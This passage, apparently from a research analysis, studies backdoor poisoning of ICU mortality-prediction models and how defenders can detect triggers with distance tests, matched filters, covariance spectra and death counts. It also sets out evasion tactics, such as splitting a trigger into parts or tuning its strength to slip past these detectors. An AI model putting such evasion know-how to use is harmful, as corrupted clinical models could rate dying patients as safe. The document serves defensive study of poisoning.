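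The argument against white noise depends on a comparison that Joe and colleagues reject. They call measures based on raw size "utterly inappropriate" for health records and propose measuring a trigger's strength by Mahalanobis distance. But white noise looks bad only when it is given the same raw size as the trigger it is compared with.

The fairer comparison depends on how large each trigger has to be for the attack to work. If a model needs a change of 5 beats to learn a trigger, white noise at 1.2 beats is harmless. But a model may well learn a much smaller change if clean records seldom vary in that way. Joe and colleagues measured attack success only for the temporal-covariance trigger, so their results don't show how much white noise an attacker would need.

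### Where the figure of 6.89 comes from

To show that a distance of 2 is small, Joe and colleagues compare it with 6.89, the average distance of a "48-dimensional vector from white Gaussian noise". The 6.89 figure describes noise in whitened data, so it does not show that a white-noise trigger has more than three times the distance of theirs.

Whitening makes clean records look like white noise too. Undoing the whitening turns a draw of this noise into a smooth series in beats per minute, with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring hours, much like a clean patient's. A distance of 6.89 is therefore typical of a clean record.

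The distance of white noise in beats per minute depends on the size the attacker chooses. If the noise entries vary as much as clean heart rates do, by 18.4 beats, the distance is about 30. At 5.3 beats the distance is 8.7, and at 1.2 beats it is 2.

The trigger is still small compared with the differences between patients. Two clean records picked at random are typically 9.8 apart, and a trigger of strength 2 moves a record about a fifth of that distance. This explains the 3% detection rate, but the same explanation would apply equally well to any other trigger that moves a record by 2.

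### All 17 variables together

The 2021 attack alters all 17 variables together. If the variables are unrelated, the trigger's squared distance across all of them is 68. The defender can also add up a record's 17 squared distances. This sum has 816 degrees of freedom and exceeds 913 in 1% of clean records. A test at that threshold catches 25% of the altered records.

The detection rate rises from 3% to 25% because the trigger's contribution grows 17-fold, while the spread among clean records grows only by a factor of √17, or about four. The defender has to combine the variables to get this improvement, because 17 separate tests, each strict enough to keep the overall false-positive rate at 1%, would catch under 5% of the altered records. Combining the variables requires only the 17 small matrices and a threshold, not an 816 by 816 matrix.

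If the trigger were white noise with the same hourly changes, and every variable had a correlation of 0.95, the squared distance would be about 1,300 and the test would catch essentially all such triggers.

Treating the variables as unrelated is reasonable for some columns. Poette and colleagues, for example, found uniformly low correlations between their four vital signs. But it is clearly wrong for systolic and diastolic pressure. With the correlation of 0.8 from the earlier example, their separately drawn triggers have an average squared distance of 22 instead of 8, and a defender who accounts for this one correlation catches 36% of the altered records instead of 25%. The calculation also treats the five ordered categories as continuous normal variables, which they aren't, so the benchmark rates may not match these exactly.

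### A defender who knows the trigger

The distance test looks for any kind of deviation, which makes it less sensitive to the trigger. Most of the 48 or 816 squared terms in the sum reflect ordinary differences between patients, and these can hide the trigger's contribution. A defender who already has the trigger can check for that pattern alone.

The standard tool is a matched filter. Vio and Andreani (2021), in *Everything you always wanted to know about matched filters*, explain it for astronomers who look for a faint signal of known shape in noise. Applied to a patient record, it multiplies each z_h by the trigger's m_h and adds up the products. The total is large when the patient's deviations line up with the trigger. Dividing it by d gives a score that follows a standard normal distribution in clean records and averages d in altered ones. With a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold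 is 2.33 and the share of altered records that the filter catches is

$$P = \Phi(d - 2.33)$$

where Φ(a) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a.

For one variable with a distance of 2, the filter catches 37% of altered records and the distance test catches 3%. For all 17 variables, with a distance of 8.2, the filter catches practically every altered record and the distance test catches 25%. Joe and colleagues designed their trigger to be hard to find, but it would be very easy to find for anyone who had a copy of it. *Adaptive non-Zero Mean Gaussian Detection and Application to Hyperspectral Imaging* (2014) describes the same choice between tests in the analysis of aerial and satellite images, where analysts use a Mahalanobis detector when they don't know what the target looks like and a matched filter when they do.

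Knowing which variable the attacker can change also helps the defender. Suppose an attacker controls only the heart-rate monitor and adds a trigger of strength 2 to that column. A test on all 17 variables catches 1.3% of these records, and a test on heart rate alone catches 3%. To catch 37%, the defender must know the trigger itself.

The defender doesn't have to know the trigger's strength. Vio and Andreani show that the filter makes the same decisions whatever amplitude the defender assumes, so knowing the shape is enough to catch weaker versions too, though less often. If the defender has to search through many possible shapes, each one adds another chance of a false alarm. With 1,000 candidates, the threshold for each has to rise from 2.33 to about 4.3 to keep the overall false-positive rate at or below 1%. The filter then catches about 1% of the altered records when the trigger is in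 one variable, but still practically all of them when it covers all 17.

A defender might learn the trigger from an earlier incident, from an attacker's code, or from a group test that finds the same additions in many training records. Otherwise, the defender can only use the blind test to judge a single patient. Even when the trigger is known, the calculation can go wrong for very steady variables. Vio and Andreani warn that the filter becomes numerically unstable when the background changes much more slowly than the signal, as it does when the trigger adds white noise to height.

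### Patients who vary more than the bell curve allows

The threshold of 73.7 assumes that readings follow a normal distribution. *Calibration of robust covariance estimation under heavy tails* (Cerioli, Perrotta and Torti, 2026) instead uses the Student-t distribution, whose heavier tails make extreme values more likely. This distribution has its own "degrees of freedom", and a lower number means heavier tails. For 48 readings and 10 degrees of freedom, which gives moderately heavy tails, the paper's formula puts the threshold at about 158.

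If the defender keeps the threshold at 73.7, the test wrongly flags about 13% of clean records. Raising it to 158 brings the false-positive rate back to 1%, but the test then catches only about 12% of the white noise, which it almost always caught under the normal distribution.

In this model, some patients vary more than others in every respect, including their hour-to-hour jumps. Adding white noise to an ordinary patient's record makes it look like the record of one of these more variable patients, and total distance doesn't distinguish the two. A careful defender would set the threshold by counting how many trusted clean records are flagged, which corrects the false-positive rate but doesn't recover the lost detections.

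The threshold needs to be even higher when the reference set is small. Cerioli and colleagues used simulations to test a robust method that estimates the covariance from a tightly grouped half of the records. With 50 records, five variables and very heavy tails, the squared threshold had to be about 1.5 times its theoretical value. The correction shrinks as the number of records grows, so it matters more for a small clinic than for the benchmark, which has 17,903 training stays.

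Experiments on real intensive-care data also suggest that single-record tests perform poorly. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) tested 24 detectors on MIMIC-IV and the multi-hospital eICU database. It scored each detector by how often it ranked an unusual record above a clean one, so guessing scores 50%. When the clean group consisted of patients over 70 and the unusual group of younger ones, every detector scored close to 50% on eICU and none did much better on MIMIC-IV.

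When a single feature was multiplied by 10, a detector based on a simplified Gaussian model scored 81% on eICU and 77% on MIMIC-IV. Detectors that measured Mahalanobis distance in a neural network's internal features scored 60% to 74%. On the same scale, the idealised calculation gives 61% for a temporal-covariance trigger in one variable and nearly 100% for white noise with the same hourly change.

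These experiments contained no backdoor triggers, and they used summaries such as a stay's mean and maximum instead of hourly readings. Multiplying by 10 also leaves a zero unchanged, so some altered records may have barely differed from clean ones. Still, if detectors often miss a tenfold change in real data, a defender should be wary of a calculated detection rate of 99.8% for a change of 5 beats.

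### Gaps and filled-in values

The simplest way to handle missing cells is to leave them out. The defender computes the distance from the measured cells alone, using the matching rows and columns of the covariance matrix, and sets the threshold for that number of cells. Any trigger values that would have been in the empty cells are unavailable to both the attacker and the defender.

For the temporal-covariance trigger, the squared distance is proportional to the number of measured cells. If 43% of cells are measured, as in the benchmark, the total for all 17 variables falls from 68 to about 29. The distance test then catches 11% of the altered records instead of 25%. A defender who knows the trigger still catches 99.9%.

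The gaps between measurements do much more to hide white noise. In the heart-rate example, with a typical hourly change of 5.3 beats, the test catches 99.8% of the white noise when nurses record every hour, 46% when they record every two hours, and 8% when they record every four hours. Clean readings differ more when they are further apart, so a jump of a few beats is no longer unusual. White-noise triggers are therefore easy to detect mainly in variables that are steady and frequently measured.

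The share of missing cells averages 57% but varies widely between variables. Poette and colleagues found only 3.8% of hourly values missing in their four monitored vital signs, although they had excluded stays with more than 16 missing hours.

Many hospital datasets reach the defender with missing values already filled in. *To impute or not to?* (2024) warns that filling in values changes the distribution of the data, but that analysts commonly treat the data as if it were complete. This can make a distance test flag many more clean records. Suppose nurses record heart rate every two hours and the software carries each reading forward. The clean series then stays flat for an hour before changing by two hours' worth in one step. A defender who applies the covariance and threshold for complete hourly data flags about 3% of clean records instead of 1%. With a reading every four hours, the defender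 flags about 5%.

The remedy is to estimate both the covariance and the threshold from clean records whose missing values were filled in the same way. A record from a ward that takes measurements less often will still look unusual, whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

Filled cells can also reveal an attack. Joe and colleagues tested a version of their attack that adds the trigger after the gaps have been filled. They call it hypothetical because the attacker would have to know the victim's filling method. It succeeded more often, since every cell then carries its part of the trigger. But when gaps are filled by carrying the last reading forward, each filled value should exactly equal the value before it, and a defender can check this without a covariance matrix. If the missingness mask shows that nobody measured the patient's heart rate at hour 11, but the value differs from the one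 at hour 10, something has altered the record.

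## Calculations for a whole dataset

A temporal-covariance trigger of strength 2 typically changes a patient's heart rate by about 5 beats a minute. Patients differ by about 18 beats, so the change is hard to detect in a single record. But Joe and colleagues draw one trigger per attack and add it to every record they poison. At a poisoning rate of 5%, 895 of the benchmark's 17,903 training stays have the same change of about 5 beats at the same hour. Averaging those 895 stays reduces the variation due to differences between patients to about 0.6 beats, while the trigger still shifts the average by about 5.

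The defender doesn't know which 895 stays contain the trigger, so can't average them separately. The trigger shifts the average over all 17,903 stays by a twentieth of its size, or about 0.3 beats, and the defender can't notice that without knowing what the average would have been otherwise. The defender has a better chance of detecting the trigger from the covariance.

### One new direction of variation

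Let x be a clean record with covariance C, t the trigger, and b a number that is 1 if the attacker poisons the record and 0 otherwise. The dataset then contains x + bt. If the attacker picks records at random, b is independent of x and their variances add. When a share e of the records is poisoned, b has variance e(1−e), so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x+bt) = C + e(1-e)\,tt^T$$

The last term adds variance along the trigger and none at right angles to it. Suppose the trigger raises heart rate at hour 10 and lowers oxygen saturation at hour 12. These changes always occur together, so the dataset gains a small correlation between two cells that may have been uncorrelated before.

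The example from here on is an idealised calculation, not a result from any paper. It assumes that no cells are missing, that the 17 variables are unrelated, and that the defender has whitened the data with the true clean covariance, so clean records have a variance of 1 in every direction. The trigger's squared distance across all 17 variables is 68, as before. A 5% poisoning rate adds 0.0475 × 68, or 3.2, to the variance in the trigger's direction, raising it from 1 to 4.2. A 1% rate raises it to 1.7.

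### The separability lemma

Tran and colleagues give a condition under which a defender can use this extra variance to separate poisoned records from clean ones. Suppose neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Their lemma says that the groups are separable if the squared distance between their means is at least

$$\frac{6\sigma^2}{e}$$

Spectral Signatures scores each record by its distance from the mean of the mixed records along the direction of greatest variance. The clean and poisoned records are "separable" if there is a cutoff with fewer than a share e of the clean records scoring above it and fewer than a share e of the poisoned records scoring below it.

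The proof first shows that if the means are far enough apart, the trigger's contribution dominates the covariance, so the direction of greatest variance points mostly along the line between the means. It then uses Chebyshev's inequality to limit how far each group can spread along that direction. For any distribution, at most 1/k² of the records lie more than k standard deviations from their mean. To reduce that share to e, k must be 1/√e, so the distance between the means has to grow like 1/√e, and its square like 1/e.

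In the whitened example, σ² is 1, so at a 5% poisoning rate the lemma requires a squared distance of 6/0.05 = 120. The trigger's squared distance is 68, so the lemma gives no guarantee here.

Tran and colleagues apply their method to one label at a time, which changes the figures considerably. About 13.5% of the training stays, or 2,420, ended in death. The attacker's 895 relabelled survivors bring the "died" class to 3,315 stays, of which 27% are poisoned. At that fraction, the lemma requires only 6/0.27, or about 22, which is well below 68.

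The margin is smaller than it looks, because the published proof leaves out a factor of 1 − 2e. Poisoned records shift the overall mean towards themselves, so the difference between the two groups' distances from that mean is smaller than the distance between the groups. When 5% of records are poisoned, this hardly matters, and a squared distance of 120 is still enough. At 27% it matters a lot, because no cutoff works for some skewed distributions with a squared distance of 22. Restoring the factor raises the requirement to about 65, which the trigger only just meets.

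The lemma also assumes an infinitely large population. For real samples, Tran and colleagues replace the 6 with 10 and require more records as the number of cells grows. They also require a poison share below 25%, so this version does not cover a share of 27%.

### Why a failed guarantee is not an all-clear

A trigger that meets the lemma's condition is separable, but one that doesn't may be separable too, because Chebyshev's inequality allows for data with far more extreme values than a hospital's records are likely to have. At a 5% poisoning rate, the proof allows up to 5% of clean records to lie more than 4.5 standard deviations from the mean. Under a bell curve, fewer than one in 100,000 would. The trigger in the example puts the poisoned records 8.2 standard deviations from the clean ones, so if the data follow a bell curve and the defender finds the right direction, the two groups barely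 overlap.

For normally distributed data, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) prove a much weaker requirement in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*: after whitening with a suitable estimate of the clean covariance, the squared distance has to grow only like log(1/e). When e falls from 5% to 1%, log(1/e) rises from 3.0 to 4.6, while 6/e rises from 120 to 600. Their theorem doesn't quite cover the attack on patient records, because it assumes that poisoned records vary less than clean ones in every direction, and adding a fixed trigger leaves the variation unchanged. The theorem also leaves its constants unspecified and needs a number of records proportional to d²/e³, where d is the number of cells. For 816 cells and e = 5%, that is about five billion records before constants.

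### When the new direction becomes visible

Random-matrix theory gives a more useful threshold. Even if the true variance is 1 in every direction, the variances measured from 17,903 complete records range from about 0.62 to 1.47, as calculated earlier. A trigger becomes visible when it produces a variance above about 1.47.

Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, work out when this happens. Let y be the number of cells divided by the number of records, and suppose one direction has a true variance λ above 1 while all the others have 1. The largest measured variance approaches

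$$\lambda + \frac{y\lambda}{\lambda-1} \;\text{ if }\; \lambda > 1+\sqrt{y}, \qquad (1+\sqrt{y})^2 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

If λ is at or below 1 + √y, the largest measured variance is the same as if the extra direction didn't exist. For a trigger with squared distance d², λ is 1 + e(1−e)d², so the trigger is visible when e(1−e)d² exceeds √y. (Their model isn't literally a mixture of clean and poisoned records, but the threshold for one added direction is the same.)

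| | Poison share | Squared distance the 2018 lemma needs | Squared distance needed to be visible | Largest variance with the trigger | Largest variance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stays, 5% poisoned | 5% | 120 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| "Died" stays only, 5% poisoned | 27% | 22 | 2.5 | 14.7 | 2.2 |
| All stays, 1% poisoned | 1% | 600 | 22 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| "Died" stays only, 1% poisoned | 6.9% | 87 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

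The trigger's squared distance of 68 exceeds the visibility threshold in every row but meets the lemma's published requirement in only one. Across all stays at a 5% rate, the lemma requires a squared distance about 27 times the visibility threshold. In this idealised setting, 56 poisoned stays would be enough for the trigger to be visible in the whole dataset, and about 21 would be enough among the "died" stays.

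The formula describes very large tables, but it also works well on small ones. With 100 variables and 200 records, Baik and Silverstein predicted a largest variance of 4.67 and measured 4.66 in one simulated normal sample. In a sample made of coin flips, they measured 4.71. The data therefore needn't be normal, though the theorem assumes that extreme values are not too common.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché had studied the same jump for normally distributed complex numbers in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, and statisticians named the threshold after them. According to *Sparse PCA* (2024), no test can reliably detect a completely random direction below the threshold. The defender can also use other information, such as the labels, so a fainter trigger isn't necessarily safe for the attacker. The table shows how much the labels help.

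If the trigger is visible, the defender can also put its measured direction into the matched filter described earlier and check each new patient for it. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the formula for how closely the measured direction matches the true one, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. For the example, the formula gives 0.98 at a 5% rate. At a 1% rate, it gives 0.84 across all stays and 0.92 among the "died" stays.

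### The case against the covariance

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They split the covariance of the data into the scatter within each class and the scatter between class averages. They argue that poisoning moves a class average only by the poison share times the trigger. If the share is small and the trigger is short compared with the distances between classes, they expect no new direction to stand out.

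They recommend looking at the trained model instead, through its curvature with respect to the input, a matrix that describes how sharply the model's error bends as the input changes in different directions. For a linear regression with weights β, this matrix is ββᵀ up to scale, so it depends only on the weights, and poisoning turns those weights towards the trigger.

In one experiment, they added a small cross to 10% of the images of digits other than zero and relabelled them as zeros. The model's accuracy fell only from 88.24% to 87.75%, and the trigger worked on 79.8% of the images they tested. The leading direction of the input curvature clearly showed the cross. The method did less well on harder image tasks. As they lowered the poisoning rate, the trigger disappeared from the leading direction well before the attack stopped working.

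Granziol and Flynn's argument about the covariance accounts only for the shift in the class average, which adds a term proportional to e², where e is the poisoned share of the class. But the poisoned records also form a separate group inside the class, which adds a term proportional to e(1−e). At a 5% share, this second term is 19 times as large as the first. Their own theoretical model, which uses white data, contains a similar term, because the poisoned data matrix gains one new direction whose size is the poisoning rate times the squared strength of the trigger.

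Most of the remaining disagreement comes from whitening. The next table shows its effect on the same 17 unrelated variables, each with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring hours. Both triggers typically change each reading by 0.29 standard deviations. In the unwhitened rows, each variable has a standard deviation of 1 but keeps its correlations over time.

| | Clean variance along the trigger | Variance added at 5% | Largest clean variance in any direction |
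|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-covariance trigger, unwhitened | 16 | 3.2 | 25 |
| White noise, unwhitened | 1 | 3.2 | 25 |
| Temporal-covariance trigger, whitened | 1 | 3.2 | 1 |
| White noise, whitened | 1 | 62 | 1 |

Before whitening, the data vary most in each patient's overall level, with a variance of 25, because a patient whose heart rate is high in one hour tends to have a high heart rate for two days. The temporal-covariance trigger raises the variance along its direction from 16 to about 19, so a defender who looks at the directions with the most variance will mostly see patients who are generally high or low. Granziol and Flynn are right about unwhitened data. The lemma is also much harder to satisfy, since its σ² is 25 and the requirement among the "died" stays is about 560 instead of 22.

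Whitening leaves the trigger's contribution at 3.2 but reduces the clean variance around it to 1. Without whitening, a white-noise trigger is even harder to detect. It quadruples the variance along its own direction, but that variance is still far less than the variance in patients' overall levels. This fits Tran and colleagues' finding that their method failed on raw pixels, although their remedy was to use a model's learned features.

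A hospital that buys a finished model can compute the input curvature without seeing the vendor's training set, provided it can calculate the model's derivatives. Granziol and Flynn also say that dataset custodians could use a spectral test on raw data before training. Their test can't be the input curvature, which requires a trained model, and by their own argument the covariance of the raw data wouldn't show the attack.

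### Which covariance to whiten with

A defender who whitens the suspect data with its own covariance removes the evidence. That covariance already includes the trigger's 3.2, so whitening divides it out and leaves a variance of exactly 1 in every direction. Wang and colleagues show in an appendix that the leading direction after such whitening is effectively random. They also construct a case in which skipping the whitening is just as bad. In that case, clean records vary little in the poisoned direction, so the filter picks a different direction, deletes clean records and leaves a higher share of poison than before.

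Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) report in *SPECTRE* that poison in real data often lies in such low-variance directions. Their method estimates the clean data's covariance from the poisoned data, using a robust estimator designed to tolerate some corrupted records. In one test on images with 250 poisoned examples, it removed 248. Whitening with the ordinary covariance instead removed 105, and not whitening removed 2.

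The robust estimator needs on the order of d²/e² records, where d is the number of variables. For 816 cells and a 5% share, that is about 270 million records. Hayase and colleagues avoid needing so many by first reducing the data to a few dozen directions, but the reduced data must still contain the trigger.

Hospital records offer a simpler option. If the attacker's target label is "died", the roughly 14,600 stays still labelled "survived" contain no triggers, and the defender can use their covariance to whiten the "died" stays. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes the same step for the internal features of language models. After new data is whitened with a trusted covariance, its directions of largest variance are those where it varies most relative to the trusted data. The defender doesn't know the target label, so it makes sense to run the comparison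 both ways. Because 14,600 stays give an imperfect estimate of the covariance, the largest variance to expect from clean "died" stays rises from 2.2 to about 2.7, still far below 14.7.

Whitening with the full 816 by 816 matrix is risky if the defender estimates the matrix only from measured cells. With the ninefold error calculated earlier, harmless variation in one direction would have a variance of 9 after whitening, more than the trigger produces in three of the four cases in the first table. Whitening with the 17 single-variable matrices is safer, but it doesn't remove correlations between variables, so clean directions such as "both blood pressures up" should still stand out a little.

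### Missing cells and real differences between patients

Missing cells weaken the pattern the poisoned records share. Suppose the cells are uncorrelated, 57% are missing at random, and the defender fills the gaps with the average. The squared distance between the poisoned and clean means then falls from 68 to about 29.

At a 5% rate, the trigger remains easy to see, with a variance of about 7 among the "died" stays. At 1%, the variance among those stays is 3.4 with the trigger and 2.4 without it. In the whole dataset at 1%, the variance is 1.49 with the trigger and 1.47 without it, which are too close to tell apart in practice. The "died" stays at 5% still meet the lemma's published requirement of 22, but not the corrected one of 65.

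Missing values in real records follow patterns. If nurses weigh most patients only once, at different hours, the altered weights begin at a different hour in each stay, so the poisoned records agree less closely. The benchmark's step for filling in missing values can also help the defender, because it spreads a single altered reading over many cells.

Poisoned records in the "died" class also differ from the others because they came from survivors, but the effect is small. Suppose the squared distance between the two classes' means is 2, which for normal data would let a linear rule rank a dying patient above a survivor 84% of the time. For a trigger drawn at random, the squared distance between the poisoned and clean groups would then typically be about 70 instead of 68. If the relabelled survivors carried no trigger, they would add 0.4 to the variance, below the 0.5 needed to be visible.

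Differences in spread are a bigger problem. Patients die in intensive care for many reasons, and their readings may well vary more than survivors' do. If clean deaths have more than about three times the survivors' variance in any direction, the trigger no longer meets even the lemma's published requirement. Real subgroups can also look like a trigger. If a tenth of the patients who died had a condition that shifted their readings by a squared distance of 30, that would add 2.7 to the variance, nearly as much as the trigger adds to the whole dataset at a 5% rate.

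A large variance is therefore a reason to inspect the records that score highest along that direction, but it doesn't prove an attack. A disease tends to affect patients by different amounts and at different hours, whereas the trigger adds the same number to the same cell each time, apart from the gaps and any rounding.

An attacker who expects this test can split the trigger. Hayase and colleagues describe attacks on images in which each group of poisoned examples carries a different part of the trigger and the attacker applies all the parts at test time. If the attacker divides the trigger in the whitened example into m equal, unrelated parts, the variance added in any one direction falls by a factor of roughly m². At a 5% poisoning rate, four parts are enough to bring that variance just below the visibility threshold for the whole dataset, and seven are enough for the "died" stays. No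 one seems to have tested whether a mortality model would still learn a trigger divided this way.

### Counting the deaths

Recorded mortality is an even simpler statistic. Relabelling 5% of the training stays from "survived" to "died" raises it from 13.5% to 18.5%. A hospital that knows its true mortality rate would notice the 895 extra recorded deaths without checking vital signs.

The smallest change the hospital could notice depends on where its trusted figure comes from. If the hospital can look up the same stays in its own death register, the two counts should agree exactly, and even one relabelled stay would show up. If it has only a long-run mortality rate, chance alone typically moves the number of deaths among 17,903 stays by about 46. An excess of 895 deaths would be unmistakable, and the 179 extra deaths from a 1% attack would be nearly four times the usual variation. The attack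 based on missing values reached 98% success against logistic regression at a rate of only 0.4%. That rate would add 72 deaths, an excess that chance could easily produce.

Changes in the mix of patients make a long-run rate less reliable than this. Even in the clean benchmark, mortality is 13.5% in the training set and, as Joe and colleagues report, 11.5% in the test set. A defender who used the test set as a reference would see a gap of two percentage points without any attack, twice the change that a 1% attack causes.

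The attacker can also relabel deaths as survivals. At a 5% rate, recorded mortality falls from 13.5% to 8.5%, which is just as easy to notice. But the poisoned records make up only 5.5% of the roughly 16,400 stays labeled "survived", so splitting the data by label barely helps the covariance test. The lemma's threshold is 110, and the variance along the trigger is about 4.5 instead of 14.4. A hospital that worries most about dying patients being rated as safe should put more weight on the death count.

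A clean-label attack leaves recorded mortality unchanged. The 895 poisoned stays would then all be true deaths and make up 37% of the "died" class instead of 27%, so the covariance test would find them slightly more easily. The two checks therefore work well together, and counting deaths takes almost no computation.

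## Theorems on effective triggers and the limits of detection

An attacker wants a trigger that the model learns easily and the defender overlooks. In simple models these aims conflict, because the most effective trigger of a given raw size points in the direction in which clean records vary least, which also gives it the largest Mahalanobis distance. The conflict is weaker for regularised and nonlinear models. No detector can find every possible backdoor.

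### The best direction for a trigger of fixed size

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, study an attacker who adds one constant trigger to a random share e of the training records and gives them all the target label. The trained model has to predict the true label near clean records and the target label near triggered ones, so it must get one group wrong where the two overlap.

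Their bounds make this precise. If "error" means the average gap between the model's predicted probability and the correct one, then

$$\text{error on clean records} \le \frac{r+h}{1-e}, \qquad \text{error on triggered records} \le \frac{r+h}{e}$$

Here r is the model's error on data like its poisoned training set, and this error normally shrinks as the set grows. The overlap h is the share of clean records in a class that lie more than a quarter of the trigger's length from the class average, measured along the trigger's direction. The overlap is smaller when the trigger is longer or when clean records vary little in that direction.

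Wang and colleagues prove that the best trigger direction for normally distributed classes with the same covariance is the one with the smallest variance. They count an attack as successful if the model's errors on clean and triggered records shrink as fast as an untampered model's would. This requires the trigger's length to grow like √(ln n), where n is the number of records. √(ln n) grows slowly, from 2.6 for 1,000 records to 3.1 for the benchmark's 17,903 and 3.7 for a million. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so these figures aren't trigger sizes.

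If clean records don't vary at all in some direction, any trigger in that direction succeeds, however small. In a perfectly kept table, for example, an adult's height at hour 10 would always equal the height at hour 11. With enough data, a flexible model could in theory learn a trigger that changes one of these heights by a tenth of a millimetre. But the simple check for varying heights described earlier would catch every triggered record.

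The bounds are more useful for ranking directions than for predicting success. The temporal-covariance trigger of strength 2 has a distance of 8.2 across all 17 variables, which gives an h of 3.9% in whitened data. At a 5% poisoning rate, the bound on triggered records is then at least 0.79, which guarantees almost nothing, but Joe and colleagues measured success rates of 97% or more at that strength.

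The experiments fit the theory but only weakly test it. In a simulation with two variables and 100 records, the model made the fewest errors on triggered records when the trigger pointed in the low-variance direction. That direction was also at right angles to the difference between the classes, so the simulation can't show which property made the trigger effective. Wang and colleagues also compared four published attacks on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The three attacks that are harder to see made larger relative changes in low-variance dimensions than the oldest attack, a plain square patch, but the attacks also differ in many other ways.

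### A formula for linear models

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, calculate how strongly a linear model responds to a trigger. They assume two equally common classes, both normally distributed, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance C. The attacker picks records from the non-target class, amounting to a share e of all training records, adds a trigger of length α in direction v to each, and changes their labels to the target class. The number of cells per record may be comparable to the number of records, but the trigger must be unrelated to the difference between the classes.

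For a model that minimises squared error with a penalty λ on large weights, the expected rise in its score per unit of trigger is approximately

$$h_v(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha}{B+D\alpha^2}, \qquad \begin{aligned} A&=\tau e q\,(1+2\tau(1-e)m)\\ B&=1+\tau m\\ D&=\tau e q\,(1+\tau(1-e)m)\end{aligned}$$

where

$$q=v^T(\lambda I+\tau C)^{-1}v, \qquad m=\mu^T(\lambda I+\tau C)^{-1}\mu$$

The factor τ corrects for the limited number of records and doesn't depend on the trigger. The trigger's direction affects the response only through q, and a larger q always means a larger response. Since q is largest in the direction where C has its smallest variance, the best direction is the same one Wang and colleagues found.

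In the formula, the response rises to a peak as α grows, then falls towards zero. A model that trains on a very large trigger needs only a small weight on it to get the poisoned labels right, so if the attacker can add only a modest trigger at test time, that trigger has little effect.

Flynn and colleagues checked this on two CIFAR-10 classes with a 5% poisoning rate. Logistic regression closely followed the theory, both on the photographs and on artificial normal data with the same averages and covariance. They also trained ResNet-18 with a 2-by-2-pixel patch at various strengths, keeping the test patch fixed and averaging 25 runs. Attack success again rose and then fell as the training patch got stronger. With the strength held constant, triggers in low-variance directions worked best. The formula and its proof don't cover networks like ResNet-18, so these results are evidence that the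 pattern is more general.

Accuracy on clean images also rose with the strength of the training trigger, because strongly marked poisoned images interfere less with what the model learns about clean data. A hospital therefore can't assume that an obvious trigger would lower its usual accuracy figures more than a subtle one would.

### Power and distance without regularisation

If λ is zero and there are more records than cells, τα²q is exactly d², the trigger's squared Mahalanobis distance. Likewise, τm becomes M, the squared distance from either class average to the midpoint between them. If the attacker uses the same trigger in training and at test time, the total rise in the score is

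$$\alpha h_v=\frac{e\,(1+2(1-e)M)\,d^2}{1+M+e\,(1+(1-e)M)\,d^2}$$

Among triggers unrelated to the class difference, only the trigger's Mahalanobis distance affects the result. Ordinary least squares makes the same predictions after any reversible linear rescaling of the data, so one can whiten the records first. After whitening, only the length of such a trigger matters, and that length is its Mahalanobis distance.

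Suppose two readings are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 0.25, while the classes differ only in other readings. The next table assumes a 5% poisoning rate and sets M to 0.5, which corresponds to the squared distance of 2 between class averages used earlier. Labels are −1 and +1, so a rise of 1 in the score is large. The last row gives results for the distance test on the two readings with a 1% false-positive rate.

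| Trigger of length 1 | Along the variance of 4 | Along the variance of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.5 | 2 |
| Rise in the model's score | 0.016 | 0.22 |
| Share the distance test catches | 1.6% | 20% |

A trigger in the low-variance direction has about 13 times the effect of one of the same raw size in the high-variance direction, but it is also much easier to detect. To get the same effect in the high-variance direction, the attacker would need a trigger of length 4. Its distance would be 2, and the test would catch 20% of the altered records there as well.

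Placing a trigger along low-variance directions therefore helps an attacker get past a range check or a human reader, because both depend on the raw size of the change. It doesn't help against a defender who knows the covariance of the clean data and uses it to measure distance.

This also suggests how much white noise an attacker would need, which the 2021 experiments did not determine. In an unregularised linear model, white noise that changes heart rate by 1.2 beats an hour should work as well as a temporal-covariance trigger that changes it by 5.3 beats, because both have a distance of 2.

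The same model shows how the attack and the distance test compare at the strengths Joe and colleagues tried. The calculation uses all 816 cells, 17,903 complete records, a 5% poisoning rate and M = 0.5.

| Strength in each of 17 variables | Total distance | Expected attack success | Share the distance test catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 44% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 4.1 | 72% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 6.2 | 86% | 8% |
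| 2 | 8.2 | 92% | 25% |

Even without a trigger, this model would misclassify 26% of the non-target class as the target class, so the 44% overstates the trigger's effect. The 92% in the last row is somewhat below the 97–100% that Joe and colleagues measured, though their data had far fewer deaths than survivals and many missing cells.

Strengthening a trigger makes it both more effective and easier to detect, but not at the same rate. With a strength of 1, an attacker keeps most of the success and nearly avoids detection by the single-record test.

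### A faint trigger in training and a strong one later

The attacker can use different trigger strengths in training and at test time. In the next table, the test trigger stays at a distance of 8.2 while the training trigger varies, with the other assumptions unchanged. The last column gives the variance along the trigger in the whitened training data, where clean data have a variance of 1. With this many cells and records, a trigger becomes visible in the covariance of the whole dataset when the true variance along it exceeds about 1.2.

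| Distance of the training trigger | Expected attack success | Variance along the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 83% | 1.1 |
| 4.5 | 96% | 2.0 |
| 8.2 | 92% | 4.2 |
| 20 | 66% | 20 |

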